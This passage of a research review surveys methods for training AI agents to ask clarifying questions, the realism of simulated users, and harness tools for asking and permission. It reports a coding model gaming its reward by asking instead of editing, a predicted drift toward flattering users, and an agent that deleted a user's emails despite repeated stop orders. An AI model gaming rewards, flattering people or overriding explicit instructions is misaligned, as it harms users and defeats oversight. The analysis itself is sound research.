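*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh et al., 2025) trains an agent that makes travel and restaurant bookings to ask clarifying questions. One part of the reward is for putting its reasoning and question in the right format. The other is a language-model judge's score for whether the question is relevant, clear, specific and useful for the task. Although completing the booking earns no reward, the agent's success rate rose from 25.6 to 46.2 percent, slightly above the 44.1 percent of Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model. The average conversation also shortened from 8.1 turns to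 5.8.

Training on pairs of successful and failed conversations worked almost as well, with a success rate of 45.7 percent, so the judge's scores may not have been essential. The reward has no penalty for unnecessary questions, and Acikgoz and colleagues warn that it could encourage long or repetitive ones in other settings. The training and test conversations came from the same collection, so the results don't show whether the skill would carry over to other tasks.

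Deng and colleagues trained a small model to help a customer-service agent by deciding, after each of the agent's actions, whether to ask the user something. Their main reward measured how much the user's reply increased the probability that the model assigned to the user's true goal. For comparison, they trained another version on a judge's scores for question quality. They trained both versions only on retail tasks.

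| Reward for questions | Success on retail tasks | Success on airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No questions asked | 16.5% | 14.3% |
| Judge's score for question quality | 18.3% | 8.0% |
| Increase in the probability of the true goal | 18.3% | 17.3% |

The two rewards worked equally well on new retail tasks, but on airline tasks the version trained on the judge's reward did worse than asking no questions. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the gap between the two versions is about five tasks. The result still suggests that a judge can rate a question highly even when it gets the agent no useful information.

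### CLARITI

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) also reward questions directly, but they first measured which kinds of information help a coding agent. They had GPT-5 rewrite problem reports from software projects to leave out certain kinds of information, such as error messages or steps for reproducing the fault. The agent's success rate was 23.7 percent across 700 of these reduced reports and 43.8 percent on the full versions.

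They then used Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. For each kind of information, the method compares predicted success with and without it, in different combinations with the others, and averages the differences. Information about the error contributed most (0.183), followed by details of how to make the repair (0.098) and descriptions of the correct behaviour (0.057). The margins of error overlap, so the order is only a rough guide.

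These values became the weights for a relevance reward. A question about the error, for instance, had a weight of 0.340, compared with 0.105 for one about the correct behaviour. Without these weights, a model could learn to ask mostly about whatever the reports in its training data most often left out, even if that information barely helped the agent.

A relevant question is useless if the user can't answer it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the reduced one didn't. Answerable questions tended to be about things the user could see or copy, such as the error output or the Python version. Unanswerable ones were often about the program's internal workings, such as the order its components run in.

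The full reward combines four scores:

reward = ¼ (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance)

Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the reduced report doesn't already answer. Diversity is the share that aren't close copies of one another or of questions about other reports. A set of questions that scores below 0.5 on either measure gets no reward, however relevant it is. Otherwise the model could be rewarded for asking for the software version in every conversation.

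The researchers used this reward to train an 8-billion-parameter model called CLARITI, which asks all its questions before the coding agent starts. They tested it on 250 reports from projects not in its training data.

| Source of the questions | Problems the agent solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
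| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| No questions, full report | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI solved only three more problems than GPT-5, so the two did about equally well, but CLARITI asked 41 percent fewer questions. Of its questions, 26 percent were about the error, compared with 10 percent of GPT-5's. When a user reported unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots, an example that reproduced the fault and the software versions. GPT-5 asked four questions, including whether the spaces were explicit or added internally by the typesetting program, which few users could tell.

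The results depended heavily on which scores the reward included. When the model was trained only to imitate example questions, the agent solved 24.2 percent of the problems. Reinforcement learning without the relevance score raised this to 32.0 percent, but reinforcement learning without the answerability score left it at 24.4 percent. The researchers conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's instructions with useless material. But removing the answerability score lowered the share of answerable questions only from 37 to 34 percent, which seems too small to explain such a large loss.

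The 37 percent figure also means that nearly two-thirds of CLARITI's questions still asked for something the user had already provided or couldn't supply. Because the model has to ask all its questions at the start, it can't help with gaps that only become visible during the work, like many of those in *HiL-Bench*.

### Separating when to ask from what to ask

Suppose an agent writing a report for the head of sales asks her "Any other preferences?" and then covers the wrong quarter. The agent was right to ask a question, but it should have asked which quarter to cover. A single low reward for the finished report would discourage the decision to ask as much as the choice of question.

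Li, Wu and Meng's method, CIGAsk, rewards the two decisions separately, in addition to the final answer. To teach a model when to ask, they train it on questions that people have labelled ambiguous or clear. The model gains 0.3 points if it asks about an ambiguous question. It loses 0.3 if it answers an ambiguous question without asking or asks about a clear one. Answering a clear question directly earns no bonus.

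To teach the model what to ask, CIGAsk calculates how much each reply from the simulated user helped:

gain = log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | same conversation without the reply)

These probabilities come from a copy of the model that doesn't change during training. If a reply raises the probability of the right answer from 20 to 60 percent, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. If the user just repeats the original request, the gain is close to zero.

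In one example, a user asked for an "operating loss carryforward" from a table that covered 2018 and 2019. A model without this training asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user restated the request, and the model gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant, was told 2019, and gave the right figure.

On a set of 1,952 financial questions, CIGAsk asked for clarification on 87 percent of the ambiguous ones and 26 percent of the clear ones. When Li, Wu and Meng removed the bonus for when to ask, it asked for clarification on only 17 percent of the ambiguous ones. When they kept that bonus but removed the reward for what to ask, it still did so on 76 percent, but the accuracy of its answers after asking fell from 0.77 to 0.70 out of 1.

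Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, use one measure for both decisions and don't need labels for ambiguity. They take a conversation at a particular point and run the agent several times from there. In some runs it first asks a chosen question, and in others it carries on as it normally would. The value of the question is the difference in results:

value of asking = average result after asking − average result when the agent carries on

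One way to estimate the value of information from a question is to try the task both with and without asking, instead of using the model's own probability estimates. Suppose four out of five sales reports succeed when the agent first asks which quarter to cover, and two out of five succeed when it proceeds without asking. The question is then worth 0.4, the difference between the two success rates.

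The researchers use the measurements to train a small predictor and the agent's own model at the same time. The predictor learns the value of each possible question, and the agent's model learns to ask useful questions and act on the replies. When a user gives the trained agent a task, it asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. The researchers keep updating the predictor during training because the value of a question changes as the agent improves. A better agent might use the reply more effectively, or it might no longer need to ask.

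On travel-planning tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with CLEAT scored 63.7 percent, compared with 50.5 percent for the best alternative method and 26.7 percent for the untrained model. When the researchers switched off the predictor and let the trained model choose its own actions, it still scored 59.5 percent, so most of the improvement was in the model's own weights.

The two methods can reward different questions. Huang and colleagues describe an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking about the user's favourite airline would reveal something about her but can't affect the choice, whereas asking when she has to arrive can. CIGAsk partly avoids rewarding irrelevant questions because it measures information about the right answer, not about the user in general. But it can still reward a question when the agent fails to use the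 reply, while CLEAT rewards a question only if the result improves.

CLEAT's measurements are harder to collect because a developer can return a simulated user to the same moment repeatedly but can't do that with a person. The predictor also chooses only among topics that a fixed procedure generates. If those topics don't include the purpose of the board report, the agent has to think of asking about it without the predictor's help.

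## Whether goal elicitation can be learned end to end

Reinforcement learning has taught small models to ask better questions, and most of that improvement is in their weights. How much this weakens premise 5, that training cannot supply the missing information, depends on how we read the premise.

Goal elicitation cannot be learned end to end if that requires the weights to contain a user's answer before she gives it. However well trained, a model may guess right but cannot tell apart two users with identical records and opposite intentions, so the harness has to give it a way to ask the user.

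The premise is mostly wrong for goals the user has already formed, if it means that a model's weights cannot contain the skill of eliciting them. The question is still open for goals the user hasn't formed, because the training experiments differ from real work in ways that matter most in that case. Their simulated users have a complete answer, give it readily and never change it. The conversations are short and usually concern one kind of task, and the model receives its reward as soon as the work ends.

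### How people answer an agent's questions

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and language models reply when an agent questions them. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent receives a short request and incomplete records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows a few facts missing from both the request and the records, for instance that one vehicle must be back by 10:00 today. The agent can question the operator before submitting a plan and can revise the plan up to twice if the operator rejects it.

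Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks. After a wrong plan, 43 percent of their replies omitted the fact that would have corrected it. A language model given simple instructions to play the operator omitted it in only 7 percent of replies. An agent that practises with such a model gets the correcting fact with nearly every rejection, so it has little reason to learn what to ask when an operator rejects a plan without explaining why.

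Although the simulated operator gave more information, the agent's first plan was unworkable more often with it (48.5 percent of attempts) than with people (32.9 percent). After revisions, the figures were 6.1 and 7.6 percent. In place of an expert's knowledge, the participants had software that checked each plan and notes that listed the facts. A real dispatcher might forget about the early return or not have heard of it yet, so agents in real use may learn even less from a reply.

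### Asking about the facts that matter

Ask2Decide also tests whether agents ask about the right things. For each hidden fact h, software calculates how much an agent could lose by not knowing it:

Δ(h) = minₓ max { L(x without h), L(x with h) }

L is the loss from plan x. It is 0 for the best plan, 1 for an unworkable one, and otherwise the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best, capped at 1. The formula finds the plan whose larger loss across the two cases is smallest. If one plan is best whether or not h is true, Δ is zero and asking about h can't improve the decision. In a candy-blending task, for example, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but leaves the best recipe the same, while the true price of maltose changes the recipe.

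A fact counts as relevant if Δ is above zero either when the agent knows only the records or when it knows all the other hidden facts. The researchers also added irrelevant facts that sound as important as the relevant ones. In one task, the best plan changes if vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 but not if vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40.

The table shows what four models had learned before submitting their first plan. The researchers used the human sessions to build a more realistic simulated operator, which answered the models' questions.

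| Model | Questions per task | First plan unworkable | Relevant facts uncovered | Similar irrelevant facts uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

When the models had every fact from the start, their first plans were unworkable on only 5 to 28 percent of tasks, so most of their failures came from facts they hadn't found out. The three models that asked regularly were barely selective in what they asked about. On 17 of the largest tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task and uncovered 37 percent of the relevant facts and 39 percent of the irrelevant ones.

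The test is harsher than an office in one respect, because the operator answers only questions about a specific item. "Is anything different today?" gets no information, although a real dispatcher would probably mention the vehicle. The researchers didn't train any of the models on these tasks, so the results measure current skill and are only weak evidence of what training could achieve. Calculating Δ could help with training, since it can score a question without a human judge. Tang and colleagues suggest using it to choose questions.

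### What unrealistic users do to training

Simulated users differ from people in other ways too. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, then gave 31 language models the same role. The models were too cooperative and gave too much information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course without objecting, and they rated its work more favourably than people did. On an index of similarity to human behaviour and ratings, the best model scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

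These differences can make an agent look better or worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were least reliable as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so an agent that trains with them may serve some people worse than others.

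Some simulated users withhold too much. In a scenario from *TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark for long conversations, the user has to join a call at 4:30 but leaves the office at 4:15. One simulated user asked for a schedule without mentioning when she leaves, so the agent could not have noticed the conflict. Other simulated users give answers that contradict the task, as 9 percent of answers did in *PersonaCUABench*. Runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the rest. Training on such conversations would penalise agents for asking a question and believing the reply.

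Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, directly measured how the choice of simulated user affects training. They trained copies of one small assistant with the same judges and algorithm, varying only the simulated user. One copy practised with a language model instructed to act like a user, and another with a model trained on messages from real users. Then 283 people worked on blog posts, stories and personal statements, comparing replies from two assistants at each turn.

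People preferred the assistant from role-play training to the original assistant 51 percent of the time, so they detected no benefit from the training. They preferred the one trained with the more realistic user 58 percent of the time. Using a larger model to role-play the user made no significant difference, but using a larger model trained on real messages produced a better assistant.

In the image-description study, Pranav M R and colleagues also used an ordinary language model as the simulated user, yet their training carried over to 76 real people. Different rewards may explain why the two studies' results differed. Pranav M R and colleagues counted recovered details, which a simulated user can't increase just by being agreeable, while Suh and colleagues used judges' scores for the overall quality of the replies. On an automated benchmark, Suh and colleagues also found that the choice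 of simulated user mattered most for creative writing and made no significant difference for mathematics and coding. Realism therefore seems to matter most in the open-ended work where goals are likely to be unformed.

### Building better simulated users

In Ask2Decide's realistic operator, software first uses rates from the human sessions to determine whether to reject a plan, how many facts to give and how long the reply should be. A language model then picks the facts that answer the question, and a second call to the model writes the reply. This design roughly halved the average difference between the operator and people across 11 measures. The operator omitted the correcting fact in 48 percent of replies after a wrong plan.

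Another approach is to train a model on the user's side of real conversations. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trained UserLM-8b this way, and Suh and colleagues followed its method. *MIMESIS* (2026) adds 13 patterns of behaviour taken from real users. Agents trained with its simulator outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with nine simulators that were new to both groups, but it isn't clear how much of this advantage would remain with people.

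A simulated user that is realistic in one setting may not be realistic in another. On Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, UserLM-8b scored 62.0, well below several general-purpose models not specially trained to act as users. People probably write differently to an airline than to a chatbot, and simulating a head of sales would require data from offices, which is scarcer than customer-service or chatbot data.

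### Answers that do not change

Even a perfectly realistic simulated user has an answer in its instructions. Many of the people in these studies also had a written answer, as Ask2Decide's operators did in their notes. These experiments therefore don't test whether an agent can help someone who doesn't yet have an answer reach one.

*How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came closer. Its simulated traveller asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but would accept a lower rating if the meals were much cheaper, a trade-off she can't describe in advance. The agent has ten units of feedback, which it can use to ask questions or show her plans. It then rewrites her request so that a planning program can find trips she would accept.

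With Gemini 3.6 Flash, showing the traveller plans that broke the stated request worked better than asking about preferences. The rewritten requests scored 15.0 out of 100 when the agent showed plans and 5.3 when it asked. The score combines how many acceptable plans a request allows with how many unacceptable ones it rules out. The planner then found an acceptable trip 35 percent of the time after the agent showed plans and 22 percent after it asked. When agents chose their own actions, they spent three-quarters of them asking questions or checking plans on their own, and a tenth showing plans to the traveller. Training that rewards only questions could reinforce this habit.

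The traveller still judges every plan by a fixed hidden formula. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show which kind of interaction works best when the user's preferences change along the way.

Kim and colleagues have come closest to training a model for unformed goals. They take a finished story, have a language model list its features, and arrange these in a tree from general to specific, such as "an animal", "a pet" and "a cat". The simulated user starts near the top of the tree and can mention only features it has already discovered. It discovers the next feature when the assistant asks about that feature directly or shows a draft that contains it. The assistant earns one point for each discovery and can lose up to one point for long replies.

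After this training, Qwen3-8B uncovered 45 percent of the features in creative writing, compared with 39 percent for the same model with instructions to help users explore. A model from *CollabLLM*, whose training had taught it mainly to ask clarifying questions, did worse because the simulated users often couldn't answer.

Seventy-five people then wrote stories, poems or essays with one of three assistants. Of those who used the trained assistant, 84 percent rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80 percent for the original model and 72 percent for the model with instructions. If the groups were of equal size, the gap between 84 and 80 percent is one person. The trained assistant also saved time. One participant wrote that it "anticipated what I was thinking." It may have found a preference she already had, or she may have adopted its suggestion and felt it had been hers.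 It's impossible to tell which from a satisfaction rating.

### Few domains, few turns and late results

Most of the training covers a narrow range of work. Pranav M R and colleagues note that their result comes from one kind of task and one model. Suh and colleagues limited training conversations to five turns, which is enough for 91 percent of the chatbot conversations in their data but not for a report that takes a week. Short tests may also hide weaknesses, since the gap between their assistants grew as conversations with the more realistic simulated user went on.

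There is some evidence that what a model learns can carry over to new kinds of tasks. A model that Kim and colleagues trained only on creative writing uncovered 55 percent of hidden features on new tasks such as travel plans, charts and web components, compared with 49 percent for the best alternative. But the gains of a model that Deng and colleagues trained on a judge's scores did not carry over from retail to airline tasks.

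A simulated conversation produces its reward within minutes. But the head of sales may not learn whether the agent should have asked about the product line until the board votes, or until customers react a year later. By then many other things will have influenced the result. The model will also have changed, which makes the late reward harder to use.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding model that Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, can retrain and release every five hours. At that pace, feedback that arrived after six weeks would be for a model about 200 versions old. Cursor prefers to train on data from the current version because older data makes training less reliable. Its users now react to most edits within an hour, but the company expects less frequent feedback as agents take on longer jobs. It also expects that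 feedback to be clearer, since people will be judging finished work.

### The case for learning from real users

Someone who expects training to succeed can treat all these limits as temporary. Models have already learned methods that engineers once wrote into harnesses, and they have become better at detecting missing information. In at least one domain, questioning skills learned in training have carried over to real people. Developers whose products have millions of real users also don't have to rely on simulated ones.

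Cursor already trains on real use. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training the company's next-edit prediction model, which handles over 400 million requests a day, on which suggestions programmers accept or reject. For Composer, the company turns users' reactions to the agent's work into rewards. In a randomised comparison, the updated model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest, but they were measured among people with their own goals, some of which were presumably still unsettled.

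Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Training could teach such a model a company's conventions, including what its staff mean by "quarter", which would reduce how often a user has to repeat herself. But the model could learn these conventions only because people there had already supplied them, so training still wouldn't provide an answer before the user does.

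### What a user's reaction can teach

Data from real use is hard to interpret. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents asked questions more often on tasks that they failed even when given the original, complete request. A developer who compared runs with and without questions would therefore find that asking was correlated with failure, even if every question had helped. Developers could address this by letting the agent ask in a random half of cases, but that would withhold some useful questions from real customers. Edits that stay in the code are also hard to interpret, because an edit may stay because it was right or because nobody read it.

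A model can also learn to exploit the reward. Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It began to ask more and edit less, until Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward. Ordinary training has the opposite problem, making models guess too much, but neither reward measures whether the answer to a question is worth having.

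Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are hard to fool, and that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is better by definition. That is a reasonable defence for code, because a broken program soon frustrates its user. It is weaker when the user hasn't decided what she wants, because there is no settled preference for the reward to capture.

Suppose the head of sales is unsure about the product line and says she is leaning towards closing it. An agent that praises the idea and writes a tidy report supporting it will probably get fewer complaints than one that points out the line's high profit margin. If she keeps the report and sends no dissatisfied reply, measures like Cursor's would count it as a success. Across many such users, training could teach the agent to flatter people and steer them towards goals that are easy to satisfy, as in Carroll and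 colleagues' model of the assistant that soothes Alice's health worries. Jackson and colleagues report no case of this, and it remains a prediction from theory.

More accurate simulated users wouldn't remove the danger. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains simulators to judge each reply as real users would, including whether the assistant followed the instruction. This should correct the inflated ratings that Zhou and colleagues found. But if real users reward flattery, an accurate simulator will reward it too.

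### A test for unformed goals

To test whether training can teach an agent to elicit unformed goals, researchers would need people who are doing their own work and haven't decided what they want. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) took a step in this direction by studying how a programming assistant affects developers' ability to discover and articulate design decisions. Its participants worked on requests such as adding access control to a web page, which requires deciding who may see what. However, the study compared two assistants rather than a model before and after training.

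A fuller test would first check that the goal is unformed. Researchers could ask each person for the same choice in two equivalent ways, a few days apart, and keep those whose answers conflict. They would then randomly assign people to one of three agents: the trained model with a simple way to send messages and drafts, the same model before training, or the untrained model in a harness with hand-written steps for presenting options. Each agent would show its first drafts in random order. Several weeks later, everyone would read a fair case for the option they had rejected and say whether they still stood by their choice. Since people tend to defend their past decisions, the comparison between groups would matter more than the overall share who stood by their choice.

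Training would have taught the skill if, in a kind of work it had not covered, people stood by their choices more often with the trained model than with the untrained one, and at least as often as with the hand-written steps. The order of the drafts would also have to make little difference to what people chose, since a large difference might mean the model had learned to persuade people instead of helping them decide. If the hand-written steps still worked clearly better however much the developers trained the model, premise 5 would be right about the skill as well as the answer, at least for goals of this kind.

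## Tools and protocols for asking and checking in

A model only produces text, so even one that always generates the right question at the right time can't reach the head of sales by itself. The harness has to provide a channel to the right person, a way to pause and resume without losing work, a record of what that person agreed to, and a rule for what happens if they don't answer. Current products and protocols provide most of this, but they handle unanswered questions very differently.

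### Three reasons to stop

An agent may stop to learn the goal, to get permission or to report progress. In each case it needs something different from the user and should treat the user's silence differently.

| Reason | In the sales report | What she has to provide | Sensible rule if she doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the goal | "Calendar or financial quarter?" | Information, sometimes in her own words | Draft on a stated assumption if it is easy to change |
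| Get permission | "May I email this to the board?" | A yes to that particular action | Don't send it |
| Report progress | "The charts are done and the commentary is next." | Nothing | Carry on |

An answer to one kind of question doesn't settle another. For example, a user who tells the agent that the directors will read the report hasn't told it to email them.

### Ask-the-user tools

In Anthropic's kit for building agents on Claude, the model asks the user questions by calling a tool named AskUserQuestion. Each call contains one to four questions, each with two to four possible answers. The kit pauses the agent while a function the developer has written shows the questions to the user, perhaps in a web form or on a phone, and returns the user's answers. The agent then continues.

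The developer can add a free-text box and have Claude attach a visual preview to each option. The head of sales could then compare two chart layouts, which would help if she won't know what she wants until she sees it.

The pause can last indefinitely. If the user might not reply until tomorrow, the developer can have the program save the session, exit and resume later.

But an agent can easily end up without the AskUserQuestion tool. A developer who limits an agent to a list of tools, for instance to stop it changing files, has to include AskUserQuestion in the list or the agent can't use it. Subagents, which a main agent starts to do parts of a job, don't get the tool. If a subagent finds two definitions of "quarter" on the shared drive, it has to pick one or report the problem to the main agent, which might not pass it on to the user.

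OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can message through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack, has a similar tool. According to OpenClaw's *Ask user*, the tool waits 15 minutes for an answer by default and an hour at most. If nobody answers an ordinary question, the agent continues with its best judgement. If the agent needs the user to do something only she can do, such as signing in to a website, and she doesn't respond, the work that depends on it stays blocked.

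This is close to the rule in the table, except that OpenClaw doesn't check whether the decision is easy to reverse. After a two-hour meeting, a head of sales may find that the agent has already chosen the report's argument. OpenClaw's web interface also displays questions from Codex that stay open while the agent keeps working, so she can answer when she is free. These questions suit information that the agent won't need for a while, since a late answer may arrive after the agent has based work on a guess.

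Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout) for waiting for Claude Code*, points out that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stops working if the user steps away while a question is on the screen. The `askUserQuestionTimeout` setting makes the agent continue after a chosen idle time.

### Planning before editing

Claude Code also has a plan mode, described in Anthropic's *permission modes*. The user switches it on with a keyboard shortcut or by starting her request with a command. The agent then reads files, runs commands to explore the project, asks clarifying questions and writes a plan. In most sessions, the software blocks edits to the source files until she approves the plan. She can also send the plan back with comments or edit it herself in a text editor.

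The plan gives the user and the agent a written record, and the agent has explored before asking any questions. The plan can still miss gaps that appear only once work is under way, as many did in HiL-Bench. Those gaps would be harder to fix if the agent's question tool worked only during planning. An early 2026 change to Codex, preserved in a copy of its code called *Agent IDE*, limited the tool to planning and told the model that it was unavailable in the default mode.

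Asking a user to approve a plan is also a weak way to find out what they want if they haven't worked that out yet. The head of sales might approve a plan that says "recommend closing the product line" and change her mind when she reads the finished argument.

### Elicitation in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. A "server" is a program that offers a tool, such as a connector to the sales database, and a "client" is the part of the harness that calls it. Sometimes the server is the one that lacks information. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), part of the specification released in July 2026, sets out how it can get that information from the user. If the agent requests the quarter's sales figures, the exchange could go like this:

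1. The client calls the server's tool.
2. The server needs to know which kind of quarter to use, so it returns a request for input instead of the figures. The request contains a message and a description of a short form.
3. The client shows the form to the head of sales and makes clear which server it came from.
4. She accepts by submitting an answer, declines by refusing explicitly, or cancels by closing the form without choosing.
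5. The client calls the tool again with her response attached. The server returns the figures, or deals with her refusal.

The difference between declining and cancelling matters because a form can close by accident or fail to load in the browser. The specification suggests that a server might offer alternatives when a user declines and ask again later when a user cancels.

Before this version, a server had to hold a connection open while it waited for the user. Now the client repeats the original call with the user's answers attached, so any copy of the server can complete the call. In the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the database company Supabase says elicitation had been difficult to support because its server keeps no memory between calls.

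The forms allow only simple fields such as text, numbers and lists of choices. A server must not use them to request passwords or payment details, and has to send the user to a separate web page for those.

The bigger limit is that the request comes from the server, so it usually covers only gaps that the tool's developer foresaw. The developer of a sales database tool would think to include a question about which quarter the user means, but not one about whether the report should defend the product line. The model still needs its own way to ask the second question.

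### The "input required" state in Agent2Agent

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard for handing work from one agent to another, possibly at a different company. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains the current version, which became final in March 2026. Every task has an ID and is in one of nine states. Four of these mean the task is over. Two others, "input required" and "auth required", mean the agent has stopped and needs a response.

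In an example from *A2A protocol*, a user asks a booking agent for a flight and then for a hotel room. The agent sets the flight task to "input required" and asks how many people are travelling. A reply that carries the flight task's ID can't be mistaken for one about the hotel. While somebody finds the answer, the software that requested the work can keep a connection open for updates, or it can disconnect and either check the task's state from time to time or have the agent notify it.

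A2A distinguishes fairly well between reporting progress, needing information and needing authority. An agent can report progress without stopping, and each of the other two has its own interrupted state. The state for needing authority, "auth required", is less clear. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines it as a need for authentication, which means proving who someone is. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) uses it for an agent that needs approval to restart a payments service. A client that treats the two cases alike could mistake a login for consent.

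A question can also fail to reach the person who knows the answer. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* uses the "user" role for any message from the client to the server, and the client may be another agent. Suppose the head of sales has an agent that gives the charts to a design agent, which asks whether to use calendar or financial quarters. Her agent can reply with a guess, and the design agent will receive it as the user's answer. To prevent this, her agent's developer would have to make it pass her any questions it can't answer from her instructions or files.

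### How mixed prompts become automatic

Software often presents requests for permission and questions about the goal through the same interface. Anthropic's kit sends both to the same developer-written function, and if the developer displays them in the same style, users have little reason to read one more carefully than the other. Supabase plans to use MCP's elicitation forms to ask users to confirm the cost of a new project or approve a query that would delete data, so a form that looks like a question about preferences may be a request for permission.

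Suppose the agent shows the user 20 prompts while preparing the sales report. Seventeen ask to open a file or run a calculation, two report progress and have an "OK" button, and one asks "Use calendar quarters?" with "Yes" already selected. Pressing the highlighted button is the right response to every prompt except the one about quarters. By the time that question appears, she has probably stopped reading, which researchers call approval fatigue. If she presses "Yes" out of habit, the agent records a decision she never made. This is worse than a guess because nobody will think to check it.

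In MCP, default answers can hide whether a user considered a choice. The specification recommends that clients fill in a form's default values in advance. If a user submits the form without reading it, the server receives "accept" and the default values, just as it would if the user had read the form and chosen to keep them.

Asking only about risky categories of action reduces the number of prompts but doesn't single out the actions that need one. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had people supervise an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, of which 11 served the day's goals and 7 went beyond them. The categories of spending money, sending information and deleting things each included both kinds. A rule to ask before every deletion would therefore interrupt the user even for deletions her request required.

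When users approve a plan in Claude Code, the same click also sets how much freedom the agent gets, even if they have thought only about whether the plan is right. The first option usually approves the plan and switches to auto mode, in which a second model reviews riskier actions instead of the user. Another option approves the plan and lets the user review each edit.

Permission settings can also reduce questions about the goal. Auto mode, now the default for most interactive terminal sessions, encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. A stricter "don't ask" mode blocks the question tool. But the mode that skips almost all permission checks still delivers Claude's questions to the user. This last design makes more sense, because a user can trust an agent with her files without having told it what she wants.

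OpenClaw separates clarifying questions from permission requests more strictly. Answering a question gives its agent no new permissions, and OpenClaw instructs the agent not to use the question tool to ask whether it may proceed or to confirm its plan. This should prevent many pointless prompts, but it also discourages the agent from showing its plan to a user who might read it and realize she wants something else.

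### The inbox that an agent emptied

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction ended "don't action until I tell you to," but the agent began deleting emails anyway.

Willison (2026), a software developer's weblog, reproduces her account and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, to stop at 6:02, and to stop again in capital letters at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one to bin everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was on. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that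 she stopped it by killing the processes there. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports the loss of hundreds of emails.

Yue attributed this to compaction, in which a harness shortens a long conversation to fit the amount of text the model can handle. The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the shortened conversation left out the instruction.

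According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), when Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it said that it did and that it had broken the rule. This reply is weak evidence about whether the rule had disappeared, because her question restated the rule, and a model can easily agree that it remembers something it has just read.

Yue's goal was clear, so a clarifying question would not have helped. The requirement that the agent stop and get her permission failed because it existed only as a sentence in the model's context. The agent could delete mail the whole time, and nothing outside the model checked for her approval. Her messages telling it to stop were also only text, but killing the processes worked regardless of what the model did next.

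Anthropic warns of the same weakness in Claude Code. In auto mode, the reviewing model treats a limit such as "don't push" as a reason to block matching actions, but it finds such limits by rereading the conversation each time, so a limit can be lost when the conversation is compacted. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the software stores separately from the conversation and applies in every mode. For Yue's inbox, the equivalent would have been a rule that blocked deletion until she lifted it, or an email login that could read messages but not delete them.

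A better model or compaction method might have kept her sentence. Such improvements would make these incidents rarer, but a user who must not lose her email has good reason to prefer a control that doesn't depend on what the model retains.

### How often agents exceed their authority

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured this kind of failure more widely. They collected 44 real cases in which agents had done something their users hadn't authorised, and expanded them into 286 tasks. In one, the user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent uses the user's account to post a reply that includes sensitive code, then reports the correct fix.

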